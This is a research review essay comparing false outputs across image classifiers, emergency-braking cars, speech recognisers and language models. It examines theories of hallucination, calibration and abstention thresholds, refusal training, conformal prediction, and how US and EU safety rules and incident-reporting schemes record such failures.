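Even at the statistical level, the theory explains a wrong birthday differently from a shadow mistaken for a stopped car. A shadow usually differs from a stopped car in ways a camera can record, so better training images should reduce these false detections. But a model can't infer Marlowe's birthday from other people's birthdays, however many it is trained on.

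### Broader theories

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid errors by giving up calibration. Using the framework that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, which has no prompts, they define a model's innovation rate as the probability that its output is a statement absent from its training data. They assume that all the training data is true, so every false statement is an innovation. They prove that the reverse nearly holds, so a model that innovates almost certainly makes false statements, whether or not it is calibrated.

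Suppose there are at most a million true statements and a trillion statements that the model hasn't seen. One of their bounds then implies that, with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the probability the model gives to new statements falls on false ones. Real language models do far better, since many of the new sentences they write are true.

The mismatch comes from assuming that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can correctly add two numbers it has never seen together. Das and Srivastava can relax the assumption by letting the probabilities differ by up to a fixed factor, but this weakens the bounds.

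In a test of this idea on simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, the innovation rate closely tracked the error rate. But an output counted as an error if a person or a language model judged that it couldn't be a review, so the test measured plausibility more than truth.

The link between innovation and false outputs does not hold for perception, where a false output is often a copy of something in the training data. When Whisper transcribes traffic noise as "thanks for watching", it repeats a phrase from its training data. An image classifier can't produce a new label either, since every label it returns was in its training set. These outputs are false because they don't match the particular sound or picture, which a framework without prompts leaves out.

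Liu and colleagues, who proposed the broad definition of hallucination as a false claim relative to a stated reference, attribute hallucination to inaccurate internal modelling of the world that shows in a system's output. This seems to describe a shared cause, and it fits a car that reports a vehicle where there is only a shadow. However, their formal test examines only the output's claims, not the model's internal state. In the experiments on blue bananas, the models that gave the wrong colour still contained the true one internally. Their outputs meet the definition, but it is far from clear that the models had represented the picture wrongly.

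The definition usefully separates some cases. Its view function specifies how much of the reference the system can observe. A system summarizing an article can see the whole article, while one asked about a Nobel prize with no documents supplied can see none of the reference and must rely on memory. The same distinction separates a missing knife in a photograph from a missing birthday. Liu and colleagues also distinguish hallucination from planning errors, in which a system has the facts right but acts badly. A car that brakes too hard for a cyclist it has correctly detected might be an example. But these distinctions divide false outputs into groups, whereas a common cause would link them.

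Another proposal is that the common problem is miscalibration. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for a wide range of mismatches between a model's probabilities or confidence and reality. When GPT-4o is asked to pick a random number from 1 to 10, it may choose 7 more than 60% of the time. Models have confidently miscounted the Rs in "strawberry", written stories full of stereotypes and used nearly a thousand tokens to work out 2 + 3. Hu and colleagues extend the idea to images, citing an image generator that gave 98% of its cookies the same shape.

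They call their framework "diagnostic rather than causal", which would mean it does not compete with the other theories. But they also discuss the objection that these problems have separate causes and separate fixes, such as document retrieval for false facts and a higher sampling temperature for repetitive stories. They reply that such fixes are only patches, and that lasting progress requires "targeting this root", meaning models' inability to represent their own uncertainty. This is a causal claim, and the separate fixes count against it because problems with one root should tend to respond to the same treatment.

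Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration gap in Guo and colleagues' image classifier without correcting any misclassifications. The improved confidence scores could still prevent harm if other software used them to decide when to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration and truth can also diverge completely in language models. A model that always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error if it is always wrong, and the largest possible error if it is always right.

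Hu and colleagues consider pretrained models often well calibrated and want later training to preserve this, while Kalai and colleagues prove that calibrated pretrained models must make errors. Both can be right, because they mean different things by calibration. Hu and colleagues mostly want a model's confidence in a claim to match the chance that the claim is true. A model could meet that standard by reporting 0.3% confidence in a guessed birthday, or it could abstain because its confidence is so low. For Kalai and colleagues, a model is calibrated if it produces high-probability texts, including "I don't know", about as often as the training source does. A model that abstained whenever it lacked a fact would be better for users but would usually fail that standard.

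### What would count against each theory

Liu and colleagues define any false claim as a hallucination, whatever produced it. Because this definition covers every false output, it can't predict which ones will occur, and no experiment could refute it.

The miscalibration theory could be tested by training models to represent uncertainty better. If poor representation of uncertainty were the root of all these problems, that training should reduce confabulation, stereotyped stories and wasted reasoning together. Hu and colleagues weaken this prediction by saying they don't expect one solution to fix all four of their categories. Without that prediction, the theory is mainly a recommendation, probably a good one, to measure calibration.

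The singleton bound makes the most precise prediction but covers the fewest failures. If a pretrained model with a small *δ*, 100 million birthday examples and a singleton rate of 20% had an error rate of 5% on birthdays, at least one of the theorem's assumptions would have to be wrong for real language models. Nobody can make a similar calculation for phantom braking, because counting how often each scene appears in a car's training images doesn't show how often the car will mistake a shadow for a vehicle.

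## Which fixes carry over, and what that means for research priorities

If two systems fail from the same cause, a fix that addresses it should help both. The table shows where each of seven causes can produce false outputs.

| Cause | Image classifier | Driver assistance | Speech recogniser | Language model | Model that describes images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Sometimes, but most pictures show enough | Sometimes, as in glare | Sometimes, as in unclear speech | Yes, as with unrecorded birthdays | Sometimes, if the encoder loses detail |
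| Distribution shift | Yes, as with cows on beaches | Probably, as with strange objects | Probably, as with long noise | Yes, as with unusual questions | Probably, as in poor light |
| Prior outweighs evidence | Yes, when grass suggests a cow | Yes, as with Cruise's bus | Yes, as with "white rice" | Possible, when it has a document to read | Yes, as with blue bananas |
| No "nothing" answer allowed | Usually | Not for the detector, but a moving car must act | No, but Whisper rarely returns nothing | No, but some models rarely abstain | No |
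| Errors build on earlier outputs | No | Slightly, through tracking | In Whisper, but not in CTC | Yes | In captions |
| Sensor artefacts | Possible | Yes, as with radar echoes | Possible | No | Possible |
| Scoring rewards guessing | Yes | No | Only when someone has spoken | Yes | In yes/no tests |

The table shows which causes can arise, not how many errors each one produces. Systems that share a cause may also need different fixes. Unfamiliar inputs can cause errors in all five systems, but collecting pictures of cows on beaches won't help a chatbot answer an oddly worded question.

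### One rule for abstaining

The most general fix is to abstain when confidence is too low. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold for pattern-recognition systems. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, *c* for abstaining and 0 for a right answer. If a system has probability *p* of being right, its expected loss from answering is 1 − *p*, so it should answer only if *p* is greater than 1 − *c*.

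Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question itself, as a confidence target *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), so answering gains points on average exactly when *p*, the probability of being right, exceeds *t*.

This is Chow's rule in different units, as Jiang (2026) notes in *Answer or Abstain*. Abstaining loses 1 point compared with a right answer, and a wrong answer loses 1/(1 − *t*). If we rescale so that a wrong answer loses 1, abstaining loses 1 − *t*, and Chow's threshold becomes *t*.

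Confidence targets of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for 75% as 2, which must be a slip. With that penalty, a model that was 70% sure would gain 0.1 points on average by answering when the instructions tell it to abstain.

The rule has spread easily because it can be applied to answers on any subject. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) applies it to forecasts, and *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies it to a language model that answers clinical questions by writing database queries.

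How much a system gains by abstaining depends on the task. With only two possible answers, the more likely one has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a system gains nothing by abstaining at thresholds up to 50%. Above 50%, Jiang proves that the gain depends on what the system has to learn.

If the task is to learn a single cut-off, such as the temperature above which an alarm should sound, the examples leave the answer uncertain only between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". Abstaining there cuts the worst-case loss by a factor proportional to 1/(1 − *t*), which is 10 when the threshold *t* is 90%. If the right answer is instead "yes" only within some unknown range, and every example so far is a "no", a short "yes" range could lie between any two examples, so the system would have to abstain almost everywhere to be safe. For this second task, with enough examples, abstaining cuts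 the worst-case loss by at most a fixed factor, however high the threshold.

### Getting the probability right

*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are well calibrated, so its system calibrates them before applying the threshold. Calibration has proved much harder to transfer between settings than the rule itself.

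Some language models judge fairly well when to abstain. When Kalai and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, it abstained on 63.2% of the questions when given no scoring rule and on 1.5% when told to answer everything. The share of questions it answered correctly rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. About 9% of the extra answers were therefore right, which suggests that most of the earlier abstentions were sensible. But four leading models of early 2026 were overconfident when asked to answer only above a stated confidence threshold. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

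Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that smaller open models hardly use the confidence threshold. The study covered 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Some models declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence.

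A poor sense of their own accuracy can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked them whether to give it. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

A more dependable method is to have ordinary software apply the threshold, as a car's detector does. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used graded questions to calibrate its probability of "yes", and compared the result with the threshold. Raising the threshold then never increases the number of answers. But when Moon calibrated the probabilities on one trivia dataset, TriviaQA, and applied the method to another, PopQA, it did worse at a threshold of 75% than offering the model the option to abstain. Image classifiers have the same weakness. Temperature scaling tuned on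 familiar pictures left the newer classifier EVA worse calibrated on heavily corrupted ones.

### A moving car has to do something

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) points out that most research on abstaining treats it as not answering, which is different from abstaining inside a larger decision system. A chatbot can say "I don't know" and stop there, but a car at 70 mph still has to do something, so deciding whether to abstain means comparing two actions.

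Suppose that failing to brake for a real obstacle is 1,000 times as harmful as stopping needlessly. If the probability of an obstacle is *p*, the expected harm is 1,000*p* from driving on and 1 − *p* from braking. Braking is then better whenever *p* exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. At a probability of 0.2%, the car should brake, even though 499 of every 500 such stops will be needless. A car that never braked needlessly would therefore almost certainly be taking too many risks with real obstacles.

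The threshold for stopping depends on the traffic. A needless stop is more dangerous when a lorry is following closely, and if failing to stop when necessary is then only 100 times as harmful as stopping needlessly, the threshold rises to about 1%.

Slowing gently is the closest a car can come to abstaining. Suppose the penalty for slowing gently is 0.05 if the road is clear and only 100 if there is an obstacle, because the car can usually still stop. With the original ratio of 1,000, driving on is best when the probability of an obstacle is below about 0.006%, slowing gently is best from there up to about 0.9%, and hard braking is best above that. These penalties are invented, but they show how a mild intermediate action can replace many hard stops without a better detector.

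Such low thresholds make calibration harder to check. If a detector gives each of 10,000 scenes a 0.1% chance of containing an obstacle, engineers should expect only about ten of the scenes to contain one. They could check a language model's 75% threshold with a few hundred questions.

The choice of action also affects which errors to count. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) measures how often an image produces at least one false detection, rather than the usual number of false detections per image, because one is enough to trigger the brakes.

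### Teaching a system to return nothing

Developers can also train a system on examples for which "nothing" is the right output. *Detection and Pose Estimation of flat, Texture-less Industry Objects on HoloLens* (2024) describes a detector for an augmented-reality headset, trained on 28,401 images that contained the target objects and 30,425 that didn't. Training on the images without target objects greatly reduced false detections.

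In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) used more difficult examples, retraining detectors to treat objects that resembled the known classes but didn't belong to them as background. For a YOLO detector, a fast type that processes the whole image at once, false detections of unfamiliar objects fell by 91% on a set of driving images. Across three types of detector and two datasets, the reductions ranged from 72% to 91%. These figures don't include how many more real objects the detectors missed. That matters for a car, because a strange object treated as background may still be something the car should not hit.

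In speech recognition, Wang and colleagues removed most of Whisper's invented text by retraining some of its attention heads on wordless sound, and word errors on clear speech barely changed. Invented outputs longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. After three passes through the training data, 69.79% of noise clips still produced text, compared with 15.51% after five. Beyond about six passes, word errors on clear speech rose faster.

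Language models can learn to refuse in a similar way, but how well this works depends on the kind of error. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, refusal training worked far better on false answers unrelated to the subject than on those based on associations with the subject. *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell, 2025) describes a driving system whose developers gave it examples of questions to refuse, such as one about the best tourist spots in London.

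Giving a model a way to abstain is sometimes enough to reduce false outputs. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) tested a detector that looks for whatever objects a user names. Adding an empty name to the list let the detector assign weak detections to that name instead of a real object, and false detections on cluttered pictures of crops fell substantially. The prompt line that offered language models the words "I abstain" worked in much the same way, but too strongly, with the models abstaining on 91% of questions. When told always to answer, they got between 35% and 61% right, so they must have been declining many questions they could have answered.

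In all three fields, training a model to give fewer false outputs can also make it give fewer correct ones. Retraining Whisper's whole decoder on wordless sound stopped it from transcribing speech. *False Detection (Positives and Negatives) in Object Detection* (2020) reports that a detector retrained only on images labelled as empty quickly degenerated, probably because some of them contained unlabelled objects. Mixing in images with objects avoided this and brought slight improvements. Moon cites work in which reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, led language models to abstain every time. This parallel reveals little about the causes of false outputs, because almost any learning system will overuse an answer if training rewards it too often.

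Examples of when to abstain are harder to write for language models than for speech recognisers. Any recogniser should return an empty transcript for a recording of traffic, but the right response to a question about Edna Marlowe's birthday depends on the model. A model should answer if it has learned the date from her obituary and abstain if it has never seen it. Developers therefore have to find out what each model knows before writing its "I don't know" examples, and then update the examples as the model learns more.

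### Guarantees and unfamiliar inputs

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers instead of one. It guarantees that the set will contain the right answer at a chosen rate, even if the system's confidence is badly calibrated. Suppose we want the set to contain the right label for 90% of pictures. We take 999 labelled pictures that the classifier hasn't seen and score each one as 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to the right label. We then sort the scores from smallest to largest and note the 900th. For a new picture, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than that.

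The set is guaranteed at least a 90% chance of containing the right label. This guarantee requires the new picture and the 999 others to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 pictures was equally likely. They are exchangeable if they all come independently from the same source, but distribution shift breaks exchangeability.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If 15% of a car's images showed fog, a method that succeeded on 99% of the clear images and 40% of the foggy ones would still meet a 90% target. Sets that contain a single label may likewise be right less than 90% of the time.

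Conformal prediction works with any model that can score possible answers, but the sets of answers it produces are not always useful. If every question were about an unrecorded birthday, a 90% set would need about 329 of the 365 dates. A set that large would accurately reflect the model's uncertainty and be a good reason to abstain. No set of ImageNet labels could contain the right answer for a picture of a Denison barb, because ImageNet has no label for it. A language model can't list every possible sentence, so researchers have adapted the method to set a threshold for abstaining instead. Kalai and colleagues and Moon both cite this work.

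A separate check for unfamiliar inputs might catch the cases that break the guarantee, but methods for this have not transferred well even from image classifiers to object detectors. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to use six such methods with YOLO detectors. They call the results "far from satisfactory", though their paper gives conflicting accounts of how the results compared with those for another type of detector.

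Some of that failure came from flaws in the tests. In images that were supposed to contain only unfamiliar objects, about 13% of the objects detected belonged to known classes, such as cars, so a correct detection of a car counted as a false output. Conversely, some images used to set the thresholds contained unfamiliar objects, such as penguins and camels, that were not labelled.

Training classifiers on stand-ins for unfamiliar pictures may help. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses background patches from the training pictures to make a classifier less confident about unfamiliar ones. The choice of stand-in matters, since the noise Hein and colleagues used hardly helped with ordinary objects from unknown classes.

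Language models need a different kind of check. A question about Marlowe's birthday looks just like thousands of others in the training text, but the text doesn't contain the answer. Some models represent unfamiliar names differently from familiar ones, but Galeone and colleagues found that Gemma could distinguish them perfectly and still invent answers. Checking whether a name is familiar also can't catch a false answer about a famous person.

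### A second source of evidence

Independent evidence, such as radar for a car or a search engine for a chatbot, can correct an error that a single source would repeat. But the evidence has to be strong enough for the decision it affects.

Suppose a camera gives a 60% probability of a stopped car ahead. The vehicle also has a radar that detects a stopped car 95% of the time and falsely reports one on an empty road 5% of the time. If the radar detects nothing, the probability of a stopped car falls from 60% to 7.3%. That is still above a braking threshold of 0.1%, so the vehicle should brake. To justify driving on, the radar's failure to detect anything would have to be about 1,500 times as likely on an empty road as with a stopped car ahead.

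A web search affects a chatbot's decision differently. The model can answer if the search finds a reliable page with Marlowe's birthday. If the search finds nothing, the model has no better basis for an answer than before and should abstain, but Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy-based scoring still rewards a guess. They add that search may not help with errors such as miscounting letters. Even with outside information, the methods that Kim and colleagues tested corrected only about a fifth of persistent confabulations.

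Robots can use the same idea. Chakraborty and colleagues describe SayCan, a system that multiplies a language model's probability for each proposed action by the probability that the robot can carry it out. If the model assigns 60% to "pick up the sponge" and 30% to "find the sponge", but the robot's chances of success are 10% and 90%, the products are 6% and 27%, so the robot looks for the sponge first. The language model acts as a prior, much like Baker and Kanade's photographs of faces, and the estimate of success corrects it.

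Object detectors can also help train models that describe images. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) cross-checked two detectors to find invented objects in a model's sentences, then trained the model to avoid them. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of responses with an invented object fell from 52.7% to 4.3%, and a score for general ability rose slightly, from 31.1 to 32.6. With only one detector, the share fell to 14.3% or 19.3%, depending on which was used. Cross-checking helped because the worse detector often reported objects that weren't there. This is one of the clearest cases of one field's tool reducing another's false outputs. It worked because the detectors and the language model made different mistakes, so its success didn't depend on a shared failure mechanism.

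### Repairs that stay local

Many effective fixes have no equivalent in other systems. Cleaning a camera lens or correcting a speed limit in a map won't stop a chatbot from inventing a date. Removing speaker names from Whisper's training transcripts stopped it from guessing who was speaking, but didn't stop it from inserting "thanks for watching" where nobody had said it.

Changes to a network's internal parts are just as specific. The heads that Wang and colleagues retrained have no counterparts in a car's detector, and Whisper's loops depended on a different head. Useful changes became harmful even when moved from English to Chinese speech, or from one image-describing model to another.

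The methods for finding such parts have carried over more successfully. Wang and colleagues took the idea of searching for responsible heads from language model research, where researchers had found "retrieval heads" that help a model use facts from long texts. Sparse autoencoders also carried over from language models to Whisper.

### Shared or separate research

Some researchers see these similarities as a reason for joint work. Kalai and colleagues argued in a 2025 talk, given by Santosh Vempala, that linking hallucination to misclassification is useful because the causes of misclassification are much better understood. Chakraborty and colleagues propose one flexible definition of hallucination for driving, robotics and question answering, and want designers to measure the certainty of a system's decisions in all three.

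An example from Chakraborty and colleagues also shows the limits of this approach. A car's vision-language model recommends a petrol station that has closed, plans a route against the flow of traffic and reports pedestrians who aren't there. A measure of certainty might flag all three errors, but an up-to-date map would fix only the first, and a check on the direction of traffic would fix only the second.

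Wu and colleagues make a case for more specialised work, arguing that better confidence scores and thresholds bring only incremental gains for detectors. Their own method relies on detectors learning to separate objects from background, which ordinary classifiers don't do. The method greatly reduces false detections, which supports their argument, at least for unfamiliar objects.

Decision rules, scoring methods and experimental techniques have generally transferred well between fields. Anything fitted to a particular model or dataset has transferred poorly, sometimes even between two sets of trivia questions. There are exceptions. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a driving system that checks its planned path for collisions and has its language model reconsider if it finds one. The method resembles an earlier one for language models. It produced no invalid paths in a short test, but the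 collision check relied on information about nearby objects, so it couldn't be expected to catch a phantom obstacle in that information.

This record favours shared work on evaluation, where the same mistakes recur. Wrong labels have distorted tests of image classifiers, detectors and models that describe images. Standard tests also contain too few inputs for which the right output is nothing. In *From COCO to COCO-FP*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that as object detectors improved on a popular test, most kinds of error declined but false detections in the background stayed common. When they added 3,772 pictures that contained none of the test's 80 types of object but had produced false detections in another detector, the score of one leading detector, YOLOv9-E, fell from 72.8 to 65.7. Speech collections that leave out wordless sound also hide Whisper's fabricated text.

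Scoring also affects which fixes developers adopt. Abstaining when its two answers disagreed lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by ten points. When Kalai and colleagues stated a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the same check raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. A speech or vision team could use that kind of scoring without knowing why language models invent facts.

Studying perception and text generation separately usually looks more useful for finding fixes. Someone trying to reduce phantom braking will probably learn more from recordings of shadows and radar echoes than from research on language models that invent birthdays. The main exception is keeping confidence accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Chow's rule and a car's braking threshold both depend on accurate confidence, and existing methods have failed to maintain it for both pictures and text. Joint research could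 compare ways of detecting when a system's calibration no longer holds, although each system would probably still need its own data to recalibrate.

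## Safety rules and incident reports: one category or several

Rules for cars and AI classify failures by their cause, by the false output or by the resulting harm. Incident reporting schemes mostly collect reports of harm, so they miss most false outputs that hurt nobody and record little about the causes of those they include.

### Steel plates and parked cars

Almost all new cars in the United States have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when the car's software predicts an imminent collision. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the federal rule for these systems in the eCFR (the online code of US regulations), requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian dummy in track tests. The car must also pass two tests for needless braking.

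In one test, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate 25 millimetres thick, of the kind that covers holes during roadworks. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two stationary vehicles 4.5 metres apart. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the deceleration the driver's braking alone would produce, where g is the acceleration of gravity.

Each test matches a plausible cause of needless braking. Steel reflects radio waves strongly, so a radar may report the plate as an obstacle. When the car drives between the stationary vehicles, the software may wrongly predict that it will hit one of them. The standard limits only the braking, so a car fails in the same way whichever component is responsible. Such a test works for any design, with or without radar, and does not depend on a theory of why cars brake needlessly.

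But passing these tests provides little evidence about other causes. Testers don't drive under bridges or overhead signs, towards a low sun, or in rain or fog. Excluding these conditions makes the results repeatable, but people suspect several of them of causing phantom braking. The tests are also too short to reveal rare errors. If a car produced one phantom every 77 hours, as in the earlier invented example, the chance of one starting during a five-second approach would be about 1 in 55,000.

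Some of the behaviour in the Tesla complaints would also fall within the deceleration limit. A car that loses 15 mph in two seconds decelerates at 0.34 g on average, which is over the limit. One that loses 10 mph in three seconds averages only 0.15 g, so it could pass unless its braking peaked much higher.

One part of the standard does deal with causes, requiring the system to detect its own malfunctions, including poor performance caused by a blocked sensor, and warn the driver. Dirt on a camera should therefore trigger a warning. But when a network mistakes a shadow for a car, the system has no such fault to detect, because all its parts are working as built.

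Two international standards divide vehicle hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken camera connection. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because the design or its specification is inadequate for the situation. Braking for a shadow and missing a pedestrian in glare both belong in this second category. The cause affects the remedy. Adding a second camera connection protects against a broken one, but adding a second identical network may not help, because both could mistake the same shadow for a car.

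UN Regulation No. 152, which covers emergency braking in cars and vans, requires manufacturers to design the system to avoid braking where the driver would not recognise an impending collision. Under this criterion, braking can count as false whether the system reacts to a shadow or to a real but harmless cyclist at the kerb.

### A proposed delay

The US standard is due to apply to most new vehicles from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, the road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the date to 1 September 2031. The extension is not final, although the headline of the announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests it is. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

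In preliminary tests, emergency braking systems in 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a faster car must recognise an obstacle from further away, when it occupies fewer pixels. A manufacturer can make the system detect obstacles at that distance by improving the detector or by lowering its threshold, but a lower threshold causes more needless braking.

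According to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a law firm's analysis, the government had already told a court in March that it was preparing a two-year extension. A legal challenge to the standard is on hold. In Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, the group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary and says it endangers road users. A decision on the deadline has to weigh both the collisions that better braking could prevent, which are the group's concern, and braking that should never happen, which is part of what the request for data is about.

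### Rules for text, transcripts and scans

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "confabulation" among the risks in AI 600-1, its 2024 guide to generative AI. It defines the term as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users, and includes text that contradicts the prompt or the system's own earlier statements. NIST suggests that confabulation happens because generative models imitate the statistical patterns of their training data, but its definition is based on the output, so a false statement can count whatever its cause.

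The guide is voluntary. It covers only generative AI, so a car's false detection falls outside it. Omissions don't fit the definition well either, because a summary of a consultation that leaves out a patient's allergy can still contain only true sentences.

The European Union's AI Act is broader and classifies systems mainly by use. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. This duty applies whether the errors are misclassifications, insertions or confabulations, so it is easy to apply across technologies. But an average accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most, as word error rate does with invented sentences.

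The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its high-risk system caused it, or probably did, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of it. Before reporting, the provider only has to investigate whether the system led to the harm. After reporting, it must investigate why the system produced the false output. Cars mostly fall under EU vehicle-approval law instead of these duties.

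Under the Act's 2024 text, the duties for most high-risk uses were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both.

Whether a tool counts as a medical device depends on what it is for. In the United States, software that analyses scans to help with diagnosis is generally a medical device, while software that only transcribes a conversation generally isn't. NHS England's 2025 guidance on tools that write notes during consultations makes a similar distinction. A tool that only produces a transcript is probably not a medical device if qualified staff can easily check its output, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation probably is.

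Whisper can invent fluent sentences, which makes that distinction look doubtful. A doctor who doesn't remember every word would need the recording to check an invented sentence, and some products may not keep it. Whether staff can easily check a transcript therefore depends on how the tool fails as well as on whether it summarises.

### Which crashes companies must report

The main US source of data on crashes involving automated driving is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It requires named companies to report certain crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Reporting requirements are stricter for automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, than for driver assistance, which a person must supervise.

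For both kinds of system, a company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, triggers an airbag or involves a vehicle hitting a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes that leave a vehicle needing a tow. The company must report less serious crashes of those systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, it must report a crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object.

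The order defines "crash" broadly enough to include some effects of needless braking. If a car brakes for a shadow and the driver behind swerves into a barrier, the first car counts as involved in the crash even though it touched nothing. But the reporting criteria exclude many milder crashes. A company needn't report a light rear-end bump that does $800 of damage to its robotaxi. If the car was using driver assistance, the company needn't report even an expensive rear-end collision if nobody goes to hospital, no vulnerable road user is hit and no airbag opens.

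NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) confirms that the limits were partly meant to filter out collisions in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car. The agency has found that reports of minor damage are less likely to help its investigations. That may be true of most such reports, but Cummings and others have looked for phantom braking in minor rear-end collisions. A fall in reported rear-end collisions after June 2025, when the new criteria took effect, could reflect those criteria as much as a change in how the cars behave.

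The reports also depend on what companies know. Consumer Reports (2026) cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one crash two weeks after it happened, from a social media post, and of the other after a month, when investigators contacted the company. Ford's remote monitoring was not designed to send crash data. Consumer Reports wants any company technically able to monitor its vehicles to be required to identify incidents. NHTSA kept its existing definition, under which a company must report a crash it learns of from any source.

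Differences in monitoring make comparisons between companies unreliable. Land Line reported in 2025 that Tesla accounted for 84% of the more than 2,000 crashes reported by all companies. That share is weak evidence about Tesla's relative safety. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer whose cars send it detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more of them. The data collected under the order also don't include the number of vehicles or the distance they drive.

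### Where the cause goes

The published data identify the company and the vehicle, and describe the road, the crash scene and what happened before and after the impact. NHTSA's summary of the data lists no separate entry for a suspected cause. A company can explain the cause in its narrative, but it can ask the agency to keep the narrative confidential. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential".

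NHTSA has a reasonable case for asking so little about causes. The order is an early-warning system, and five days after learning of a crash, a company may not know what its software detected, so requiring it to state a cause would produce many guesses. NHTSA wants reports based on allegations so that it can investigate while the evidence is fresh, and it can demand more information later.

Under these reporting rules, early uncertainty about an incident's cause can become permanent. A company must update some reports when it receives important new information, but NHTSA does not require it to look for more. If the agency doesn't investigate, the public record may never include a cause. Even its long investigation of Tesla's phantom braking ended without a published cause.

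Older reporting rules are even less informative. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that manufacturers' quarterly early-warning reports don't identify which vehicles have automated driving or driver assistance. They cover deaths only if someone has already alleged a defect. These reports could not show a pattern of needless braking linked to one version of the software.

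### Two events that hurt nobody

Suppose a car using driver assistance slows by 15 mph under a bridge, and the driver presses the accelerator and carries on. Suppose also that a clinic's transcription tool adds "takes warfarin" to the note of a patient who has never taken that blood thinner, and the doctor deletes the words.

The crash order doesn't require companies to report either event. Some commenters in 2026 wanted it to include near-misses. NHTSA declined because of the extra work for companies, and said it also relies on owners' complaints and media reports. The driver could complain, as thousands of Tesla owners did, and describe the bridge, the sunshine and the empty lane, but can't see whether the software reported a stationary vehicle. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, when it could reconsider near-misses.

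The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit an event, and editors link it to published reports. Editors have also labelled some entries with the known or possible technical failures behind them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents and hazards in news stories and sorts them by features such as the type of harm. Both collections can include events involving cars and chatbots, but they are unlikely to include an event that nobody has written about.

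US rules for medical devices require manufacturers to report even a malfunction that hurt nobody, if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. A false entry for a blood thinner might have to be reported, but only if the transcription tool counts as a medical device.

| Scheme | What leads to a record | Needless stop | Invented sentence | Where a cause could appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
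| NHTSA's crash order | A sufficiently serious crash | No | No | The company's narrative |
| Complaints to NHTSA | An owner's decision to complain | If the driver complains | No | The owner's description |
| AI Incident Database | A submission about harm or near harm | If someone publishes and submits it | If someone publishes and submits it | The description or editors' labels |
| OECD monitor | News coverage | If a news outlet covers it | If a news outlet covers it | The news story |
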